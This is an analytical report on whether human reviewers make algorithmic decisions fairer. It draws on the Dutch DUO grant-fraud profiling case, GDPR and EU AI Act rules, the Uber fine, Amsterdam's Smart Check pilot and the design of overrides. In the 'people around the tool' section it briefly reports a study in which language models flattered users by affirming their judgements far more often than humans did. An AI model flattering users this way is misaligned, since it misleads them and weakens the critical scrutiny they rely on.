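The press account also left out the most important figure for the manual step. Within the high-risk group, where DUO made about three-quarters of its selections, caseworkers chose students with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as students of Dutch origin. The 1.8 figure applies to a "low-risk" group that also includes students with average scores.

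The score could explain part of the 5.5, because caseworkers started at the top of the list and students with a non-European background more often had the very highest scores. But this group made up only 43.5% of the "very high" category, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students whom caseworkers selected.

In 2019, the score contributed even less. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to be labelled high risk, partly because DUO had no parental address for many immigrants and put them in the "unknown" category. Caseworkers still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often. The same calculation for 2019 gives a ratio of about 1.0 for the score alone, so that year's disparity came from manual selection.

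### What could explain the caseworkers' choices

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the gap, but noted that work instructions could have. Suppose each group has 100 high-risk students, and 60 of the students of Dutch origin live in student houses, compared with 20 of the others. If caseworkers skip student houses and visit one in ten of the remaining students, they visit 4 students of Dutch origin and 8 of the others, a ratio of 2, without considering anyone's name or photo. A ratio of 5.5 would require a larger difference in housing or other instructions with a similar effect, such as the instruction to look for students living with relatives.

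This does not rule out prejudice. The cause of the gap was outside the scope of the audit, and the auditors had only totals, without the reasons for each choice.

By Algorithm Audit's counts, DUO found misuse in about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background and 17% of visits to other students. If those findings were correct, caseworkers had good grounds for many of the extra visits. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking, but that does not explain the higher rate per visit.

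The findings are open to doubt, however. DUO needed little proof, and its inspectors' judgements may have been biased. Random checks in 2014 and 2017 found misuse by just under 4% of recipients, but the samples were too small to compare groups, so it remains unknown whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. They were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

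### What the safeguards revealed

DUO had warnings from the start. Cursor reports that PwC, a consultancy investigating for the ministry, found evidence from 2010 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". A few years later, DUO noticed "a certain bias" in inspectors' reports. In 2020, DUO emailed a student and 28 others and accidentally left their addresses visible. The student saw that all but a few of the recipients had non-Dutch surnames and went to a lawyer, who raised the matter with DUO and then in court.

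Court cases showed a similar pattern. In June 2023, journalists reported that 32 lawyers had represented 376 students against DUO, and that 367 of those students had a migration background. Cursor describes this as 98% of all court cases, but the figure covers only these lawyers' clients, and there were almost 1,500 court cases in total. The pattern also could not show where the problem lay, because when most penalised students come from one group, most of those who go to court will too, even if the courts treat everyone alike.

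Only Algorithm Audit's 2024 audit showed how much each stage contributed. PwC had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods and could conclude only that the checks very probably targeted students with a migration background too often. Algorithm Audit could do this because Statistics Netherlands matched DUO's records of scores, selections and outcomes with data on students' origins. Much of this evidence was already ten years old, so a similar audit could have found the disparity long before.

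In November 2024, the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that the algorithm was discriminatory, but it did not examine manual selection, where most of the disparity arose. The later test by Holstege and colleagues did not examine manual selection either. It found similar disparities in the algorithm's scores without using demographic data.

### What the safeguards prevented

The warnings did not change how DUO selected students. In 2017, a scandal over childcare benefits led ministry officials to ask whether DUO's risk model used race. They concluded that it used "objective criteria" and therefore could not discriminate. An inquiry in 2021 reached a similar conclusion. Both looked at what went into the selection and did not count the selected students by origin, which would have shown the disparity.

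DUO's annual evaluations could have supplied that count, but Amnesty International reports that they covered only costs and benefits, and ended in 2017. Neither DUO nor the ministry carried out a human rights impact assessment. In 2011, the minister judged the risk profile adequate because the share of visits that found misuse rose from 28% in one pilot to 41% in the next. The minister did not compare these rates with random checks, and nobody tested how the profile affected different groups.

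Objections and court cases helped some students. According to the journalists, more than 6,000 of almost 10,000 accused students objected, and about one in five succeeded. Students also won about a quarter of the court cases. But the members of parliament Bamenga and Soepboer (2024) pointed out in a motion that some needed years to win at the highest court. They added that people could not take discrimination complaints about this kind of government action to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body.

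Algorithm Audit found no bias in the objection procedure itself, because DUO upheld objections equally often regardless of the student's origin. Equal rates at this stage do not correct a disparity from an earlier one. Suppose 860 of 1,000 penalised students have a non-European background, all 1,000 object, and DUO upholds 20% of objections in each group. Of the 800 students still penalised, 688 have a non-European background, which is still 86%.

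Students also had little chance to challenge the selection. Most of the lawyers Amnesty International interviewed did not know that DUO used a risk profile until the press reported it. From 2022, DUO's standard explanation listed several criteria but omitted type of education. District courts heard about the profile in at least 11 cases between 2013 and 2023, and apparently did not investigate discrimination in any of them. In one case, DUO explained that vocational students more often lived with their parents. The court found that this made it "not unreasonable" to use type of education, although students who live at home and claim the lower grant are not committing fraud.

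The profiling ended because of the press reports. In June 2023, the minister stopped it and told DUO to select students at random.

### The 2024 ruling and the refunds

On 29 October 2024, the District Court of Overijssel ruled in the case of a young student at the lowest vocational levels who was registered close to her parent's address. The minister admitted that the selection method had led to indirect discrimination, but argued that it had not influenced the home visit or the decision that followed. The court disagreed. It relied on Algorithm Audit's findings and held that the selection was unlawful, so DUO could not use the evidence from the visit. Without that evidence, the decision to withdraw her grant could not stand.

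This reasoning could apply to everyone whom DUO had selected in the same way, whether or not they had misused the grant. Two weeks later, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all such decisions since 2012, affecting about 10,000 people. In a letter to parliament, the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) acknowledged that students who had deliberately abused the grant would also get their money back. The government considered this undesirable, but concluded that decisions based on unlawfully obtained evidence would not hold up in court.

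The operation was expected to cost €61 million. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) divides this into €47 million in repayments, or about €4,700 per case, and €14 million in implementation costs. The repayments returned money that DUO had taken, but did not cover the debt, stress or interrupted studies that some students described to Amnesty International, although the press often called the €61 million compensation. In 2026, the government set aside a further €80 million for payments of up to €2,000 to students who had undergone the discriminatory checks, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

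## Justifying human review in an impact assessment

Neither DUO nor the education ministry assessed beforehand how the fraud checks would affect different groups of students. Caseworkers more than tripled the disparity when they chose whom to visit. An assessment might not have helped, because DUO could truthfully have written that a caseworker, not the risk score, made that choice, and readers might have taken the caseworkers for a safeguard.

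An impact assessment is a structured, written judgement of a system's likely effects on people, and it includes the measures meant to limit harm. Organisations usually write it before using the system. If human review is one of the measures, the assessment has to give reasons to expect it to work.

### A bare claim and a justified one

To justify relying on human review, an impact assessment has to cover the reviewer's task, authority and time per case, the evidence that reviewers detect the errors that matter, and the expected effect on each group. Stating that "a person makes the final decision" only identifies who signs. The table uses an invented bank whose officers review every refusal its tool recommends.

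| Question | Bare claim | Justified claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Officers check refusals" | Officers check whether the tool used wrong or outdated income data |
| Authority | "Officers can override the tool" | An officer can approve loans of up to €20,000 without a manager's signature |
| Time | "Officers have adequate time" | Four officers with six hours each review 240 refusals a day, which allows 6 minutes per file |
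| Evidence | "Officers are experienced" | In a trial, officers found 30 of 50 wrongful refusals in group A and 15 of 50 in group B |
| Effect on each group | "Review prevents discrimination" | Wrongful refusals would fall in both groups, but much further in group A |

The justified claims are useful because some of them reveal problems. Suppose the trial also found that a proper check of income documents takes 15 minutes. The four officers could check only 96 of the 240 refusals. The bank would have to hire more officers or select which files to check, and that selection can itself disadvantage one group.

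The last row follows from the one above it. If the tool refuses 40 creditworthy applicants a month in each group, and officers catch 60% of the errors in group A and 30% in group B, 16 wrongful refusals remain in group A and 28 in group B. Review has corrected 36 mistakes but created a gap of 12 between the groups. Dropping review would close the gap but leave those 36 mistakes uncorrected. The bank would do better to find out why officers miss so many errors in group B (perhaps they cannot read foreign tax documents) and run the trial again.

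A trial like this also needs plenty of correct refusals, because an officer who approved everyone would catch every planted error. Officers who know they are in a trial will probably check more carefully than usual, so the detection rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

Studies done elsewhere can supplement a local trial but rarely replace it. For example, a bank whose officers see every applicant's name cannot rely on results from the Danish recruiters, who saw no names.

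### What data protection law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

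A bank can stay outside Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so it has a motive to overstate what that person does. European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require meaningful involvement and "not a token review". The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. Rijo explains that, under the ruling, a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Employing a loan officer therefore may not keep the bank outside Article 22 if the officer nearly always does what the score suggests.

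Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. One of its examples is a systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This example is not limited to solely automated processing, so a bank whose officers review every case must still do the assessment. The bank must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address them. Human review is normally one of those measures. Article 35 does not specify how much evidence a measure needs, which leaves room to claim without support that human review reduces the risks.

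The United Kingdom loosened its rules on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR began to permit significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, with tighter limits on those involving data such as health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. A British bank may therefore do without a loan officer if it informs applicants, hears their objections and has a person reconsider on request. If it keeps the officer to avoid those duties, it must be able to show that the officer's involvement is meaningful. The law sets no minimum time per file or detection rate, although ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

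### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because its software had blocked drivers on its own. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the decision, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, this happened between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

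The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the central finding was a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions.

Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's claims that it never automated permanent deactivation and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers Uber blocked on suspicion of fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

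The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should have looked at these decisions first. The size of the fine will encourage other companies to add a reviewer, but the case gives little guidance on how good the reviewer must be. If Uber had paid someone to confirm each block in ten seconds, the dispute would have been over whether that review was meaningful. The case also did not depend on whether the blocks fell more heavily on one group of drivers. Passengers' ratings may be biased, and a reviewer who saw only a driver's average could not have noticed any bias.

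The same authority has tried to define a better standard in draft guidance, which it put out for consultation in March 2025. It argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could fully automate a decision even where a person could have made it. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have looked different under that text.

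### When the AI Act's duties begin

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on human review, but the relevant ones do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, and Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone kinds, including tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. The rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, also shows that the Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028.

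The original date was 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* records that the law postponing it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay covers both the organisations that develop these systems and those that use them (deployers, in the Act's terms). High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. An assessment written in December 2026 that cites Article 14 or Article 27 as a binding duty is therefore wrong, though a bank can sensibly use both as a template. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

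Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, reviewers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the article does not mention algorithm aversion or selective adherence. An organisation could therefore follow the text closely and prepare its staff for only one of the ways reviewers go wrong.

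Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organisations to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The requirement applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use tools for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It generally does not apply to a private employer using a hiring tool. The assessment must describe how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. It must also describe human oversight and, separately, what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

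This separation helps anyone judging an assessment. If a bank writes "A loan officer reviews every refusal", that belongs under the oversight item and leaves the other item blank. The bank could fill it by naming someone who monitors refusals by group and has the power to act on them.

An organisation needs data on ethnicity to predict the effect on ethnic groups, and the GDPR tightly restricts such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments extend the legal basis for some processing to detect bias. This may remove a common reason for leaving the last row of the table empty.

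### Canada and the United States

Canadian federal departments assess a tool's impact with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the tool on one of four levels. At the lower two levels, the tool may make decisions on its own. At the upper two, in the 2021 wording that Green quotes, decisions need "specific human intervention points" and a person must make the final one. The department must also publish the questionnaire results.

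Grading lets a department spend less effort on a parking permit than on an asylum claim. But it also makes the score determine whether human review is required. Once a tool reaches the third level, a department can satisfy the rule by involving a person, even if no one has tested how that person affects the decisions.

American federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An official's signature on the decision does not exempt a tool, because the output can still be a principal basis for it. Agencies must test high-impact tools before use, write an impact assessment, monitor the tools, train and assess their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to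 comply or stop using the tool, although senior officials can grant waivers. The memorandum does not cover private banks or employers.

The American list comes closest to requiring a justification for human review, because agencies must assess the operators as well as the tool. But neither country's rules expressly require agencies to measure how reviewers change outcomes for each group.

### Green's case against relying on review

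Green argues that rules requiring human review can do harm even when organisations obey them. Green's term for this review is "human oversight", meaning a person's judgement on an individual output. Of the 41 policies in the survey, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

Green thinks each approach fails for a different reason. A ban on solely automated decisions changes nothing in most of the controversial uses, such as bail and child welfare, because officials already make the final decision. Discretion helps only if people override the tool in the right cases, and most of the evidence Green reviews suggests that they don't. The policies that call for meaningful input never define it, though their requirements are broadly similar: reviewers should be free to disagree with the tool,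 understand it and consider all the relevant information.

Assessments often promise explanations and training as ways to reach that standard, but the studies Green cites give little support for either. Explanations did not help people use predictions better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more. Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. Having people make a preliminary decision before they saw the tool's suggestion did help in experiments.

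A further argument is that when everyone wrongly believes human review works, the algorithm itself can escape scrutiny. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias in the score, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough for that purpose. By relying on discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough.

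Human review can also shift blame for a system's errors from the people who chose it to the people who use it. After a facial recognition system led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. He had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department, not the detectives, had chosen it.

Green therefore proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool in two stages before using it. In the first, the agency shows in writing that the tool is suitable and that evidence supports any human review it relies on. Suitability depends on how reliable the tool has proved and how much discretion the decision needs. If the tool is unreliable and the decision needs much discretion, people should decide alone. If the tool is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, the tool can make most of the decision, and too much human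 involvement may make the results worse. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless tests show that the tool improves their decisions.

Those tests would start in a laboratory with members of the public, because they are quick to recruit and can reveal obvious problems. Later tests would involve the officials who would use the tool. The agency would also have to plan how to monitor reviewers afterwards. None of the policies Green surveyed required testing people and the tool together before launch.

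In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides. Green models this stage on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it.

Research published since 2022 supports Green's demand for evidence more than it supports his pessimism about human review. Access to a risk score helped child-protection workers reduce racial disparities, and about a tenth of the bail judges did better than their tool. It would have been wrong to assume that review failed in those cases, but an agency could not have known in advance that its own reviewers would do well, so it had reason to test them. Laboratory tests also have limits, since European professionals and American volunteers responded very differently to biased advice. Public approval is not sufficient evidence either, because a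 majority may be content with a tool that mainly burdens a minority.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did most of what Green's first stage would require. From 2019, the city developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. A caseworker already did this job, and the city found nothing wrong in more than half of the resulting investigations. Reporters obtained several versions of the model and the test data, and described the project in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

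The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The team defined fairness as an equal burden of wrongful investigations across groups. It also measured the caseworkers by this standard, which organisations rarely do before they launch a tool.

| Who or what flagged applications | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
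|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Model after correction | Neither | – |
| Corrected model in the live pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women |

The first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data, so that applications with errors counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. Afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests.

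In the pilot, both the model and a caseworker assessed each of nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look, and it was biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

The assessment found a serious bias in the first model and an unsuspected one in the caseworkers, but it did not predict how the corrected model would treat new applicants. The reporting does not explain why. One possible cause is that the model was trained only on people the city had investigated, then used on everyone who applied. Because the caseworkers who chose the earlier cases were biased, the people investigated would have differed from the applicants in ways that mattered to the model's results.

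Chance may also have contributed. Suppose a pilot includes 800 applicants from each of two groups, all with nothing wrong in their files, and the tool flags 5% of one group and 7% of the other. The 95% confidence interval for that 2-point gap runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the pilot could not rule out equal rates. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 2,200 such applicants in each group. Assessors should calculate the required sample size before the pilot begins and specify which result would end it.

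The reporters found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had missed because it had not checked that group. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, since equal rates for each characteristic do not guarantee equal rates for combinations of them. The published results compare the model with caseworkers working without it, so they do not show whether investigators would have searched a file more thoroughly because the model had flagged it.

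In the consultation, the city's data protection officer, an independent data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, got the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 it asked for the experiment to stop. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. The city went ahead and did not tell its elected council until the month it had set for launch, whereas under Green's second stage the council would have voted first.

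In November 2023 the responsible official, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### The cost of delay and the bias of unaided officials

When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers its own tests had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

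The best reply to Green is that if people decide alone until an agency has proved the case for a tool, the agency never has to show how well those people decide. Green answers in part that rejecting a tool need not mean keeping the status quo, because an agency can reform its work in other ways. Amsterdam, for example, could have used what it had learned to change how caseworkers select files.

Delaying a tool that would have helped also does harm. Suppose a welfare office wrongly investigates 100 people a month, and a new tool would lower that to 80 if it works and raise it to 130 if it doesn't. A proper test would take six months. Without one, the office would take two years to notice that the tool was bad. Skipping the test would therefore spare 120 people a wrongful investigation if the tool works, but cause 720 more if it doesn't, so the office should test unless it is at least 86% sure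 that the tool works. If the test were quicker, or a bad tool took longer to notice, the office would have to be even more confident to skip the test. This calculation assumes that the test gives the right result, which Amsterdam's tests before the pilot did not.

### The people around the tool

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) accepts that reviewers are an unreliable safeguard. Banks argues that research and the AI Act concentrate on the relationship between one person and one system, but that the quality of review depends more on relationships between people, including reviewers' dealings with each other, with the tool's developers and with the people their decisions affect.

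The argument starts from research on expertise, which treats skill as something professionals produce by working with others, rather than a fixed possession. A loan officer might, for instance, ask a colleague what an unusual payslip means. Banks expects AI to make such conversations rarer, because a precise-looking score or fluent text makes people feel they do not need to ask. A study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and that users preferred these models. People who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues. Banks adds that review by users alone has repeatedly failed to prevent bias, so reviewers also need to work with developers, and developers should study how the office operates as well as consult individual experts.

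This suggests some questions for an impact assessment that a description of the reviewer's task and powers would not cover. An assessor can ask whom an officer consults about a doubtful case, whether the schedule leaves time for this, and what happened to the last fault an officer reported to the developer. Smart Check offers some support, since benefit recipients got the city to remove variables it had planned to use.

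However, Banks proposes but does not test the theory that better relationships reduce bias. The 49% figure comes from language models, which respond to what the user writes, and may not apply to a tool that prints a risk score. Close working relationships can also spread bias. If experienced caseworkers teach new ones that students who live with relatives are suspicious, the whole office will agree, and each reviewer will be reassured by the others' judgement. An organisation that counts teamwork among its safeguards therefore needs the same evidence for it as for any other form of review, including the results for each group.

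## Setting rules for overrides and recording reasons

An organisation needs usable records to find out whether its reviewers reduce bias or add it. Earlier choices limit what those records can contain: which cases go to a reviewer, whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the tool's output, which details the screen hides, and what grounds permit an override. For example, if a bank displays the recommendation as soon as an officer opens a file, it cannot record what the officer would have decided without seeing it.

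### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Many organisations let a tool settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines such rules under UK law, using hypothetical cases from lending and criminal justice. It argues that they look neutral but can burden some groups more than others.

They measure a prediction's uncertainty by its entropy. If p is the tool's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay, then:

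H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the tool gives a p of 0% or 100%, and 1 when p is 50%. A bank that refers every applicant with p between 30% and 70% to an officer is using an entropy threshold of about 0.88.

Tools are often less certain about groups with few or incomplete records in the training data. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and the tool sends the applicants it is uncertain about to officers, 100 from group A and 300 from group B. Officers wrongly refuse 10% of the applicants they see, and the tool wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. Group A has 55 wrongful refusals and group B has 65, although neither the officers nor the tool treats the groups differently. Three times as many people in group B also have to wait for an officer.

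Some of this uncertainty may come from errors in the model. Suppose the tool gives each applicant in a group of recent immigrants a 50% chance of repaying when 80% of them would repay. Correcting the estimate would lower the entropy from 1 to 0.72, and these applicants would no longer need review. A model's probabilities can be right on average for all applicants but wrong for one group, so the bank has to check them for each group.

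The bank can withhold an uncertain prediction and leave the officer to decide alone, or show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues argue that either practice could amount to indirect discrimination. They think a warning is easier to defend, because all applicants go through the same process and the officer still sees the prediction. A court could also ask why the bank had not corrected the model or set separate thresholds for each group.

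A warning can still do harm, and Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases in which the tool tentatively favours an applicant but the officer refuses. If 40 people in group A and 120 in group B have a favourable prediction with a warning, and officers refuse a quarter of them in each group, group A loses 10 approvals and group B loses 30. Sargeant and colleagues also say that most overrides by lenders are no better than random or favour groups that are already better off, but the study they cite, by Angelova and colleagues and described earlier, is about bail judges. It is not yet known whether warnings lead to different override rates across groups, so the bank should record which cases carried a warning.

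### Judging before seeing the recommendation

An external audit found that Spanish police officers agreed with Viogén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS cites this figure in its 2025 paper and acknowledges that the high agreement could reflect justified trust. The paper suggests that, when a task is not urgent, reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the tool's, which makes automation bias easier to detect.

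*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that nobody can tell whether a reviewer relied on the advice unless the reviewer's first judgement differed from it. Such disagreements have four possible outcomes.

| Reviewer's first judgement | Tool's advice | Reviewer's final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
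| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct reliance on the tool |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

When a loan decision is made, a bank rarely knows whether the officer or the tool is right, but it can count how often officers change their minds. Suppose officers initially want to approve 50 applicants in each group whom the tool would refuse. After seeing the recommendation, they switch to refusal in 10 cases in group A (20%) and 30 in group B (60%). The difference suggests selective adherence, unless the files in group B were weaker. If officers' first judgements already differ between comparable applicants in the two groups, the disparity started with the officers.

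Green's review found that judging before seeing the recommendation can also improve the final decision. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), judging first reduced overreliance, but people preferred and trusted designs that didn't require it. A bank should therefore expect some officers to rush their first answer to get to the recommendation.

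*First Impressions* (2026), a study of online shopping, found that AI-written summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they came before the customer reviews and when they were negative. A recommendation to refuse a loan might similarly influence a loan officer more than a recommendation to approve it, though a study of shoppers is weak evidence about lenders.

Officers should also rate their confidence in the first judgement. In a small exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's, and found that more confident people were less likely to switch. Without a rating, the records look the same for an officer who abandons a firm and well-founded view and one who had no real view.

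Judging first does not remove an officer's own bias, and it may make the officer more attached to a biased first impression. The bank has to compare the first judgements by group as well as the final ones.

### Hiding personal details

The May 2026 checklist from the EDPS includes an interface that masks sensitive data reviewers do not strictly need. The stated purpose is data protection, but masking may also limit bias. It perhaps did so at Jobindex, where recruiters could not see names or photos.

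Masking is rarely complete, because a school, a street or a language certificate can reveal a person's origin. It can also remove useful context. An officer who cannot see that an applicant took parental leave may mistake a temporary fall in income for a lasting one. A bank could hide the name, photo, sex and place of birth, leave the income documents visible, and log each request to see more.

Hiding sex from the officer is a separate decision from leaving it out of the tool. Gillis and colleagues found that leaving it out of the tool can preserve an officer's exaggerated belief about women, but they assumed the officer knows who is a woman. An officer who doesn't know a person's sex can't apply that belief to them.

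The bank should keep a record of the details it hides from officers, so that an analyst can compare groups. It can store sex and, where the law allows, ethnicity in a separate file under the same case number.

### Showing how the tool's errors differ by group

Another approach is to tell reviewers about the tool's bias while they decide. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 48 American volunteers who had no expertise in parole: 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

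Participants decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates. The researchers took criminal histories from real records in Broward County, Florida, and assigned the same histories to Black and white male and female candidates, so race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. They added photographs to make any bias more likely to appear.

Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The order of these conditions varied. The chart showed which race the tool was more accurate for when recommending denial, by how much, and how much each type of information contributed to the difference. The researchers simulated the recommendations, which were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

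For each participant, the researchers calculated the size of the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group it favoured. The last row of the table shows the differences that chance alone would produce if an unbiased person made the right decision 60% of the time.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
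|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Average accuracy gap by race, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average accuracy gap by sex, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions significantly fairer. But the gaps would have shrunk even without the charts, because participants decided more cases in each successive column. Someone who judges four Black and four white candidates will often do better with one group by chance, and that difference tends to shrink over 32 cases. The measure counts only the size of each difference, so chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

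Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and reported that the unequal numbers of cases did not add significant variability. But the measured gaps are so close to what chance would produce that the experiment gives no clear evidence that the charts reduced bias. The gap by sex fell about as much as the gap by race, although the charts were only about race.

On average, 45% of each participant's parole denials were correct when they decided alone, compared with 63% with the chart, but each person's figure for deciding alone is based on very few denials. Participants followed the recommendations about equally often with and without the chart (57% and 59%), and found the system with charts the hardest to use. A better test would give each condition the same number of cases, use a tool with a known bias and recruit people who make such decisions professionally.

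### Deciding what justifies an override

Reviewers need to know when they may override the tool. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The professionals interviewed for the European Commission's experiment also wanted clearer guidance.

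A bank could publish a short list of grounds, with examples of evidence that would and would not be enough.

| Ground | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool used wrong or outdated data | Recent payslips that contradict the income it used | "Income looks too high" |
| The tool did not consider a relevant fact | A signed contract for a better-paid job | "Seems reliable" |
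| The tool was not built for this kind of case | Foreign income records of a type missing from its training data | "Unusual file" |

Overrides should meet the same standard of evidence whether they help or harm the applicant. The bank may still require a second officer to check any refusal of someone the tool would approve, since this kind of override most worries Sargeant and colleagues. That would make refusals slower than approvals, so the bank should state the reason for the rule and monitor defaults.

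No list covers every case, so officers also need an "other" option with space to explain. The bank should revise the list if they use this option often, and check whether the listed grounds favour one group. For example, a rule that accepts only employment contracts as proof of future income helps salaried applicants more than freelancers.

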